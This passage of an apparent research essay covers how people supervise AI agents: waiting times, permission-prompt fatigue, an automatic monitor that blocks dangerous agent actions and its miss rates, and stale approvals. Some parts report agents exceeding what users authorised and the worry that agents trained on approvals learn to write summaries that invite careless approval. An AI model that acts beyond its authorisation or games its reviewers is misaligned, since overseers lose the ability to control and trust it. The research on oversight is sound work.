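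A faster model shortens only the middle part. On one question in that experiment, people predicted that AI would save them more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer. The question required a lot of reading and thought about the model's response, and a faster model would not have shortened either.

People's estimates are a poor guide to how much time an agent saves, and waiting makes even careful records hard to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which 57 experienced open-source developers recorded how long they took on more than 800 tasks, with AI tools allowed for some and forbidden for others (METR, 2026). Some developers told METR they had trouble reporting their time because they often did unrelated work while an agent was running.

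Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, waits 30 minutes and spends 15 minutes checking the result. If the developer counts the wait, the task took 55 minutes and the agent saved 8% of the time. If the developer did something else useful during the wait and doesn't count it, the task took 25 minutes and the agent saved 58%. Neither figure is quite right, since the first treats the whole wait as lost time and the second ignores the time and attention lost in switching back and forth.

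METR considered it a more serious problem that 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed tasks on which AI helps most. In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had also taken part in METR's earlier study and 4% less for new recruits, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR called the data very weak evidence for the size of any speedup.

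### Can waiting make people think?

Some designers argue that a delay can also be useful if it gives people time to think before they accept what a machine tells them. Whether the evidence supports this depends on what people do during the delay and when the delay comes.

Tan and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before showing the first word of each answer. All of them used the same model, so a longer wait did not mean a better answer. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness 5.8 out of 7, compared with 6.1 in the two slower groups. They also found the answers slightly less useful than the 9-second group did. The delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts people wrote or how often they copied the answers. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was deliberating, and only five described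 using the time productively, for example by planning their next question.

Even that benefit may not carry over to everyday use. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Congestion slowed some answers regardless of their content. Visitors were not detectably more likely to vote for slower answers, and each doubling of the wait for the first exchange lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points.

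How an answer appeared on the screen mattered much more. The website sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of displaying a new one as the model wrote it. Chen and colleagues compared identical texts shown both ways. The texts won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once, and voters were more likely to call the instant versions superficial or incorrect. People may find gradual text easier to read or may give credit for visible effort, but the data cannot separate these explanations. Either way, people's ratings are a poor measure of whether a delay helped them judge an answer.

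Experiments with known right answers provide better evidence. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice immediately. Others had to click for it, make their own choice first or wait 30 seconds. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in those three conditions followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the advice immediately.

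The three demanding designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that waiting is especially effective. The designs reduced the harm from bad advice but did not remove it. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate advice, 27% with a demanding design, and 49% with no AI.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested two ten-second delays. Their participants answered a science question, saw a simulated AI's advice and then gave a final answer. When participants reported high trust in the AI, a forced pause after the advice made them less likely to accept wrong answers. When they reported low trust, an "AI is thinking" message before the advice did not help them use the advice better.

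The two delays had different purposes, so this was not a direct test of timing. One plausible reason the pause after the advice worked better is that participants had already given their own answer before the message appeared, and had nothing new to consider until they saw the advice. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people who had to wait 30 seconds could use the time to form their own view.

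A pause doesn't guarantee independent thought, either. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), long pauses before typing a prompt appeared among nine people who relied heavily on the model during a quiz, but not among those who relied on it little. Some heavy users said they had disagreed with the model and then let it persuade them.

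### When a faster agent helps

A faster agent helps most when it brings the wait down to a few seconds, because the user can then stay on the task. To do that for the median wait of 76 seconds, the agent would have to work about eight times as fast. Halving the wait to 38 seconds would save time, but the user would still have to choose between watching the agent and leaving to do something else.

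Speeding up a long run could even make the choice harder. An agent that takes 25 minutes leaves its user time for other work. If a new version takes three minutes, the user gets the result sooner but may get less done in the meantime. A user who doesn't need the result right away might do better to hand over several such tasks together, as Dargo does, than to wait for each one.

This doesn't justify keeping agents slow to make people think harder, because the wait comes before there is anything to check. If a decision is important enough to justify a pause, the agent can finish as fast as possible and the interface can hold back the "accept" button for ten seconds while the user reads the result.

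## Permission prompts: approving actions at the speed an agent proposes them

A permission prompt is a message in which an agent asks a person to allow one specific action, such as running a command or changing a file. Coding agents stop during a turn to send these prompts, and a person decides whether the action goes ahead. A ten-second pause before someone accepts an agent's finished work causes little delay, but ten seconds for each prompt adds up quickly.

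### Hundreds of small decisions

The software around the model compares each tool call with a set of rules before running it. Claude Code's original default was to ask before running a command or modifying a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The user could allow the action, refuse it or tell Claude Code to stop asking about that kind of command.

Most prompts in commercial agents display the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). That line may reveal little about what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. To judge it properly, the user would have to read the script.

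In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the model took a median of 4.9 seconds per step and the tool took 0.1 seconds, so an agent that never waited for a person could often propose a new action every five seconds. Many actions, such as reading files, need no permission, but a developer quoted in Salerno, Gao and colleagues' *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) still complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of decisions at dozens or hundreds a day.

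If a developer gets 200 prompts in a day and is willing to spend half an hour on them, each one gets nine seconds. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 people took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision when they saw only a short description of the action, and 38.6 seconds when they also saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. At those speeds, 200 prompts would take about 54 minutes with the short description and more than two hours with the full information. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or four hours a day over a five-day week, so reviewing the full information would take more than half of that time.

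Permission prompts have no deadline, but the agent gets nothing done while it waits for an answer, so people look for ways to avoid them. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them.

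### One dangerous command among the safe ones

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with an automatic check for subscribers to its individual and team plans. A second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic supported the change with an experiment.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with an automatic check's decisions on the same commands.

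| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943 dangerous ones, only six more than the check stopped alone.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. But fatigue can explain only a small part of why testers missed dangerous commands, since they missed about five in six even early in a session.

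Part of the decline may also reflect a difference in which testers reached the 50th prompt. People who click without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have made up a larger share of that group. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command or accounted for the testers' speed.

### What an approval rate says about attention

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and suggests that many click by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of requests deserved refusal. Someone who refused 3% of requests at random would have the same approval rate but catch almost none of the bad ones.

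Most requests are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, a higher rate than for single commands. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible. But users can also reject a plan because they want something different, such as another database, without having noticed any danger in it.

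Surveys give more direct evidence of inattention. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code.

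Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and people seem more likely to overstate their care than to understate it.

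### Why the testers may have missed it

The experiment avoids the ambiguity of the approval rate because the vendor knew which command was dangerous, but it may not show how people behave at work. The testers were in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and some may have read the command and decided nothing there was worth protecting. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

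Anthropic sells the product and published the experiment in its announcement of the feature that the experiment supports. The software developer Simon Willison responded that confirmation fatigue is real and that the check is better than constant prompts (Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). But he also noted that the check missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have stopped attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

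The experiment also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic measured these separately. An earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded what its user had authorised. Even if people guarding their own code were three times as good as the testers, they would catch about 41% of dangerous commands, half as many as either version of the check. The check would probably still do better than people working under better conditions, although the gap might be smaller.

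The testers saw many prompts, may have answered quickly, and had only one dangerous prompt to catch, so the experiment cannot show how much each of these contributed to their poor results. Repetition alone can reduce vigilance, as Bainbridge described. People also respond less to alarms after many false ones, according to older research cited in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of people reviewing AI-written code. Breaks might help restore vigilance, but only cutting needless prompts would help with the effect of false alarms.

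Two smaller experiments had very different results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands. In one group, 34 people decided on all 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Hossain and colleagues gave each participant 12 requests, half of them unsafe, and varied how much information came with them.

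| What people saw | Share of requests that were bad | Typical time per decision | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent's commands (Anthropic) | One per session | Not published | 14% |
| Errands described in plain language | 7 of 18 | 8 seconds | 60% |
| A short description of the action | 6 of 12 | 16 seconds | 45% |
| Exact details, instructions and a full log | 6 of 12 | 39 seconds | 68% |
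| The same facts with a summary of the consequences | 6 of 12 | 33 seconds | 76% |

Participants in Yan's experiment took only about eight seconds per action and still refused most of the bad ones, so quick decisions are not always poor. But bad actions were common and relatively mild, such as buying an airport lounge pass nobody had requested, and anyone could understand the action descriptions.

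In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who took longer generally did better, but they also had more information. The short description often left out the evidence they needed. In one scenario, the agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, and only the earlier steps show that the report contains data the user wanted to keep private. More time with the short description would not have exposed the problem, so the explanation was at fault rather than the timing. The summary of consequences seems to have saved some reading time. There were also fewer unsafe approvals with the summary than with the log, but that difference could be due to chance.

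### Testing time on its own

An experimenter could test whether more time would help by repeating Anthropic's study and varying how long the "approve" button stays inactive, for example 0, 10 or 30 seconds. Everyone would see the same commands in the same wording, with the same number of earlier prompts and the same share of dangerous commands. Groups with shorter delays would do neutral work between prompts so that all sessions lasted equally long.

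If people given a 30-second delay caught far more dangerous commands, the original testers were probably answering too fast, and slower or fewer prompts would make people safer. If they still caught about 14%, they either did not use the extra time to read the commands or read them without recognising the danger. Eye-tracking could show which. With 1,053 testers split into two equal groups, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 13.6% to 20%.

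Repetition and rarity would need separate tests. To test repetition, some testers could see the dangerous command after five prompts and others after 50. To test rarity, dangerous commands could make up one prompt in 50 for some testers and one in five for others. The results would matter for design, because delaying every prompt is a poor remedy if the main problem is that people almost never see a dangerous command.

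### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Many users no longer approve each action. In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its agents and found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The longest turns grew much more, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026 before declining somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the decline came from a rapid influx of new users and from people returning to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

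Approving each action is impractical in such long turns. The average step in the logs from Zhu and colleagues took about 28 seconds, so a 45-minute turn would contain almost 100 steps. Even if only half needed permission, the user would have to answer a prompt about once a minute and could hardly do anything else.

New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

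This may be right, but Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more human input, and that the default settings pushed new users towards approvals. The two trends are also separate averages, so they don't show that the people who switched off approvals are the ones who interrupt.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%), so most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. Interrupting works well when an agent has misunderstood its task, since the user can redirect it before it wastes another ten minutes, but it works less well for a deletion that finishes in a fraction of a second.

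Anthropic uses the study to argue that regulators should not require human approval for every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The later experiment supports that argument, but it does not show that watching and interrupting would catch the commands the testers missed.

### Automating approvals or supporting the people who give them

One response to approval fatigue is to let an automatic check handle routine actions and give people fewer, larger decisions. In Claude Code, a fast filter flags suspicious actions and a slower second stage reconsiders them. The fast filter flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's tests. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over the approvals. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes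 to live systems themselves.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not give an agent permission to overwrite its history. A user who read the permission prompt would know whether they had meant to allow that.

It is also unclear whether people make better decisions when they have fewer to make. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and left ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The participants blocked 54% of those seven, compared with 60% in the group that decided on all 18 actions. A third group set rules in advance, but mostly chose "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The session took only about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time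 to set in. Fewer prompts might help more over a full working day.

Another problem with approving whole plans is that the agent may not do what the plan describes. The facts behind the plan can also change after the user approves it.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who spend their days approving an agent's work become less attentive and lose the skills they need to judge it. Their careless approvals could then make the agents worse. If developers train agents on approvals as a sign of success, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that invite more careless approval.

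Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design for the reviewer's attention. An interface could ask people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or group related actions into one review. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. They could also track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

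How people adapted to search engines is a poor guide to how they will adapt to agents. A search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for authority to act while its plan is still unfolding. Anthropic's autonomy study suggests that people do adapt how they supervise agents, but it does not measure whether they catch more mistakes.

The two responses overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and limits on what agents may do without asking. Their approach would need these measures, because answering a 20-second question at each of 200 prompts would take more than an hour a day. For routine commands, the evidence for the automatic check is much better than the evidence for any attempt to make people read every prompt. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals seem more useful for the remaining decisions, although the proposals have not been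 tested together.

The main disagreement is about whether people judge important plans better or worse once a machine handles the routine cases. They may have more attention for the plans, or they may lose touch with the work. Employers could test this by planting errors in plans and checking, over several months, whether reviewers who still approve some commands catch more of them than reviewers who no longer see any.

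## Approvals and actions based on out-of-date information

A person can review an agent's plan carefully and still approve a mistake, because the facts may have changed since the agent checked them. Suppose an agent that restocks a warehouse sees at nine o'clock that 40 units of a part are left, and asks the manager to approve an order for 200 more. The manager approves it at noon, and the agent places the order at once. But a colleague ordered 200 of the same part by phone at half past ten, so the warehouse now has twice as many on the way as it needs.

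The check-to-use gap in this example is three hours, from when the agent read the stock level to when it placed the order. The manager may have needed only a minute to decide, but a quick decision doesn't help if the message still gives the stock level from nine o'clock.

The approval can also go out of date before the agent acts, because the manager based it on the situation described in the message. If the supplier's website is down until two o'clock, the agent will place the order two hours after the manager approved it and five hours after reading the stock level.

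### How quickly an approval goes out of date

Suppose that about once every five hours something happens that would make the order wrong, such as a large delivery, a cancelled sale or a duplicate order. That is 0.2 changes an hour. If the rate is constant, the chance that nothing relevant has changed after t hours is

e^(−0.2t)

After three hours, the chance that the information is still current is e^(−0.6), or about 55%, so the manager's approval is almost as likely to be out of date as not. If the order depends on several facts that change independently at the same rate, the chance that all of them are still current falls faster.

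| Time since the agent read the facts | Chance that one fact still holds | Chance that three facts all still hold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 98% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 55% |
| 3 hours | 55% | 17% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 1% |

One easy improvement is to recheck the stock level when the manager opens the message. If the manager decides within a minute, the chance that a single fact is still true is over 99%, even if the message sat unopened for three hours.

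The constant rate is a strong assumption. Stock levels barely change at night but can change several times during a morning delivery, so an approval that waits overnight may be safer than one that waits from nine until noon. Facts can also change and then return to their earlier state.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, simulated five self-adjusting computer systems and found that the effect of delay varied widely. They applied a fixed rule to each proposed adjustment, then applied it again using the system's state some steps later. After eight steps, the verdict had changed for 48.4% of proposals in a network of connected devices, but for only 5.3% in a service that assigns jobs to servers. In an online marketplace, it had changed for 16.5% after one step and 32.7% after eight. If verdicts had kept changing at the first step's rate and never changed back, the eight-step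 figure would have been 76%, so many presumably did change back. An approval's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it still holds, unless someone has measured how that system behaves.

### Gaps of a few seconds

When nobody has to approve anything, the gap may last only seconds. Research on how agents handle stale information is recent. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and put only two in the category for this problem.

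Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks and judged by hand that 56 could go wrong if a fact changed between two tool calls. They then tried three defences together: rewriting the user's request, monitoring for risky sequences of tool calls, and joining two calls into one. The share of runs in which the agent relied on an earlier reading fell from 12% to 8%, or by about three runs in 66. The study counted these runs even if nothing went wrong.

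Among the defences, rewriting the requests removed the flaw from only two plans, and the monitor detected just 14% of the risky plans that the agent produced. Joining the calls worked better, cutting the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. For the warehouse, even a 1.77-second gap is harmless, because at 0.2 changes an hour, the chance of a relevant change in that time is about one in 10,000. Gaps this short matter when facts change within seconds or when somebody changes them on purpose.

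Web pages often change in the time an agent takes to act on them. An agent that operates a browser captures the page, reasons about it for perhaps 5 to 15 seconds and then clicks. In that time, a late-loading advertisement can move a button, or a price can refresh. An agent told to pay at most $600 for a ticket may see a price of $500, decide to buy and end up paying $700.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. Seven agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three identify buttons by their place in the page's code instead of their position on the screen, so a shifted layout did not mislead them, but they still failed whenever a value changed or a time limit ran out. The purpose-built pages changed on a schedule designed to expose the problem, so the results don't measure how often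 agents miss such changes in everyday browsing.

Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents. While the model reasons, the software records changes to the page's structure, text and layout. Just before the click, it looks at the record, and if anything has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. Over ten runs of each case, the agent failed in all 14 cases without the check and in none with it. Telling the model to watch for page changes made no measurable difference. The check took less than 0.05 seconds and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between checking and clicking.

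Jiang and colleagues counted a cancelled action as a success in this test, although the user still had no ticket. Many pages refresh advertisements constantly, and the researchers acknowledge that these harmless updates can also stop the agent. They measured the failures the check prevented and the delay it added, but not how often it would interrupt someone for no reason.

### Which changes should stop an agent

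An action can still be right when the information behind it is out of date. If the warehouse has sold two more units since nine o'clock, the agent's figure of 40 is out of date, but the order is still a good idea.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how well different checks separate harmless changes from dangerous ones. They scripted 16 kinds of database operations, such as restarting a failed job or deleting an unused file. Sometimes another program altered the data just before the agent's change took effect. In one pair of cases, an agent tries to publish a data set that has passed validation. In the first, an update to an audit field changes the record's version number but doesn't affect the decision. In the second, a failed validation also changes the version number, and publishing would now be a mistake.

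Without a check, 45.5% of the agent's actions were unsafe. Three checks at the moment of writing prevented all of these unsafe actions, but they differed greatly in how often they stopped the agent after harmless changes.

| What the software checks | Harmless changes that stopped the agent | Operations completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
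| Whether the record's version has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| Whether the facts that the action depends on still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

The last column covers all cases, including those where stopping was right and those where another program had already done the job properly. Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of harmless and dangerous changes, so the percentages don't show how often either occurs in real systems.

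Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* with an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit and waits for approval. If the limit falls to £90 while it waits, the refund can go ahead. If the limit falls to £50, or another worker has already paid the customer, the agent has to stop. Software that reacted to every change required replanning in all 84,000 test runs where the change was harmless, while software that checked a list of conditions let those actions go ahead and stopped all 126,000 invalid ones. But the 210,000 runs repeat only 15 distinct cases, and developers wrote the conditions by hand.

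In both studies, the checks missed problems when the list was incomplete. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions did not mention, such as an expired approval or an exhausted quota. The check on relevant facts let all five through, while the two broader checks stopped three. When Lyu and colleagues removed the link to the decisive fact in 10% of cases, about 10% of unsafe actions got through. In the warehouse, the duplicate order would still have gone through if the developer had remembered to check the stock level but forgotten open orders.

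Checking only relevant facts seems best for routine actions whose conditions people understand well. For a rare, irreversible action, a broader check is safer because an incomplete list of relevant facts may do more harm than a few unnecessary questions.

### What needless stops cost

Suppose that the warehouse's stock record changes 0.8 times an hour and that a quarter of these changes make the order wrong, which gives the same 0.2 relevant changes an hour as before. The comparison of remedies below assumes that the manager always approves after three hours and that the record and the list of facts are complete.

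| Remedy | Orders that go ahead wrongly | Orders stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0% |
| The approval request expires after one hour | 0% | 55% |
| Stop if the record has changed at all | 0% | 46% |
| Stop only if a relevant fact has changed | 0% | 0% |

If every stop triggers a new request to the manager, who again takes three hours, an order with a check on relevant facts needs 1.8 approvals on average and takes about five and a half hours. With a check for any change, it needs 11 approvals and takes 33 hours. The manager would probably stop reading the requests long before the eleventh, as many users of coding agents already do.

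A fixed expiry time is easy to build, but it blocks slow approvals even when nothing has changed and doesn't catch changes that happen before a quick approval. The limit's starting point also matters. A one-hour limit that starts when the manager clicks "approve" would not have prevented the duplicate order, since the agent acted immediately after the click. Shraga and colleagues measure an approval's age from the observation it was based on, and by that measure the manager's approval would have been two hours over the limit.

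They also propose an expiry time that depends on the situation:

lifetime of the approval = distance from the limit ÷ recent rate of change

Suppose the order makes sense as long as the warehouse has fewer than 100 units. If it has 40 in stock and the level has been changing by about 10 an hour, the approval would stay valid for about six hours. With 90 in stock, it would stay valid for about one. The formula gives only an estimate, because it fails if a delivery brings 200 units at once.

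In the simulations, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were correct at first had become wrong eight steps later. The flexible expiry time lowered this to between 0% and 1.8%. Shraga and colleagues measured the effect on performance in only one system, the network of connected devices. There, a fixed deadline lowered the average performance score from −960 to −1,200, while the flexible one left it at −960. An exact rule gave the approvals in this comparison, which isolates the effect of delay but leaves out the mistakes that a person or a language model would make.

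Blocking an action can also lead to repeated attempts. Zheng and colleagues tested four small language models after software blocked an unsafe action. When the notice contained only a version-change message and a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models tried the same action again 48.2% of the time. When it named the failed condition and gave the current value, they did so 1.6% of the time. The software would block the repeated attempts too, but each one wastes time. A person facing the same vague notice might also just click "approve" again.

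### Checking and acting in one step

A check just before acting still leaves a short gap between the check and the action. Databases can close it by combining the check with the change, for example by recording an order only if the stock is below 100 at that instant. Zheng and colleagues compared this with software that checks the facts and then writes the change in a separate step. When they forced a change into the gap, the separate check was no better than no check, with 45.5% of actions unsafe. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of actions were unsafe. The separate check is probably good enough for many purposes, but not if someone could deliberately time a change or if a single mistake would be very expensive.

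The combined step took about 0.2 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to avoid it, but it protects only the facts that the database itself can check. In one test by Lyu and colleagues, the refund limit was stored separately from the order. The limit changed after the check, and the database made all 100 refunds because the order had not changed. When the database also had to check the limit's version, it rejected all 100.

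The warehouse has the same problem. Its database can check the stock level, but it can't check in the same step that the supplier hasn't raised the price. The supplier would have to accept conditional orders, such as orders with a maximum price. Browsers have no equivalent for clicks, and Jiang and colleagues suggest adding a way to submit an action that takes effect only if the relevant part of the page is unchanged.

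### Pausing for approval and resuming later

The July 28, 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, changed how tools wait for people. Previously, a tool that needed an answer mid-task often kept a connection open until the person replied. If the connection timed out or the server restarted, the task could be lost.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes the new procedure:

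1. The agent's software asks a tool to do something, such as deleting a database table.
2. The tool's server replies that it needs more information. It can include a question for the user and a token that records where it stopped. The request then ends.
3. The agent's software puts the question to the user, however long that takes.
4. It sends the original request again, with the user's answer and the unchanged token.
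5. The server checks the token and continues, or asks another question.

Any copy of the server can handle the second request, so nothing has to stay running while the person decides. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) quotes Supabase, a database company that plans to use the procedure to ask users before its tools run a query that would delete data.

The rules for resuming mostly concern security. If the token affects what the server permits or does, the server must verify that nobody has altered it. The server should also check that the same user is returning the token, that its short expiry time has not passed and that it belongs to the same request. These checks do not stop someone from using a token twice, so a server that must act only once has to prevent reuse itself. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this by marking an approval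 as used before the action starts. A crash may then force the user to approve again, but it cannot lead to a second payment under the same approval.

None of these checks establishes that the facts still hold. A token that records 40 units in stock can pass all of them after a delivery has raised the number to 240, because a valid signature shows only that nobody has tampered with the figure. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, advises developers to leave out of the token anything the server can safely recompute from the original request. This mainly keeps tokens small, but it is also a reason to have the server read the stock level again, which is easy because the server's code runs from the beginning on the second request.

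*Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) presents a demonstration in which an agent asks for approval to run a script that deletes an old table of users from a live database. The request uses a signed token that expires after five minutes. When the answer arrives, the server checks the token's signature and age and confirms that the database and script names match. If any check fails, it refuses to run the script. But those checks alone would not reveal that a colleague had edited the script without renaming it, or that another program had started using the table again.

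Other designs evaluate an action again after a person approves it. In *Faramesh* (2026), an approval updates the system's records, and the software then applies its rules to the action again. *Right to History* (2026) sends an approved action back through all its checks, because the agent's permissions may have changed during the wait. *HGC* (2026) checks authority and approval again immediately before sending the request.

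Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, also store the facts behind each approval. In their example, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior employee. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The software withdraws permission to pay and sends the claim to a senior employee. The old approval would remain invalid even if the estimate later returned to $4,800. A check of only the current amount would then let the payment through without another question, but the approver would not learn that the estimate had risen by half and fallen back.

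In a scripted test with 42 cases, this software found 15 approvals that later changes had invalidated. It held back 14 of the actions, but the other had already taken effect and needed correcting. Bhadane and colleagues compared the software with a system that never rechecked anything, so the test does not show that storing the facts works better than a check just before payment.

Short expiry times can also run out before people answer. The developers whom Zhu and colleagues studied took more than 20 minutes over one message in ten. If approvers were as slow, at least a tenth of their answers would miss a five-minute limit. The warehouse manager would always miss it. A longer limit gives a thief more time to use a stolen token, but the server can reduce that risk by tying the token to one user and one request. For the warehouse order, the server could accept the manager's answer all day,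 but it would need to check the stock level and open orders again before buying anything. If the order no longer made sense, it would also need to show the manager what had changed.

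## Agents that answer too late in a changing environment

Rechecking the facts before acting can keep an agent from doing the wrong thing, but the facts may change again while the agent rethinks its decision. An agent can use up all its time this way even when it doesn't have to wait for anyone's approval. Suppose someone queueing in a shop asks an agent to message the guests for that evening's party, wait one minute for replies and then say how many glasses to buy. If the agent takes another two minutes to count the replies, the shopper may already have paid.

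### Why most tests hide an agent's slowness

In most tests of AI agents, the simulated world stops while the model thinks, and nothing else happens until its action has been carried out. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *System1-Arena* that most tests for web browsing, customer support and coding work this way. Pausing makes results easier to reproduce, because delays from a busy server can't lower a score. But it also means that a model that takes a minute for each decision can score as well as one that takes a second.

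Newer tests let the world run on. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, convert thinking time into frames, the small steps in which a simulation moves forward:

frames that pass = seconds per decision × frames per second

In an environment that runs at 30 frames a second, 120 frames pass while an agent takes 4 seconds to decide. The agent stands still during that time, then acts on an observation that is 4 seconds old.

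Zheng and colleagues applied this rule to agents that rescue valuable objects from fires, floods and strong winds. The scores below are the share of the objects' value that each agent saved, averaged over the three hazards.

| Agent | Seconds per decision | Actions per run, clock running | Score, clock paused | Score, clock running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
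| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 9 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.5 | 11 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 0.0 | 26 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

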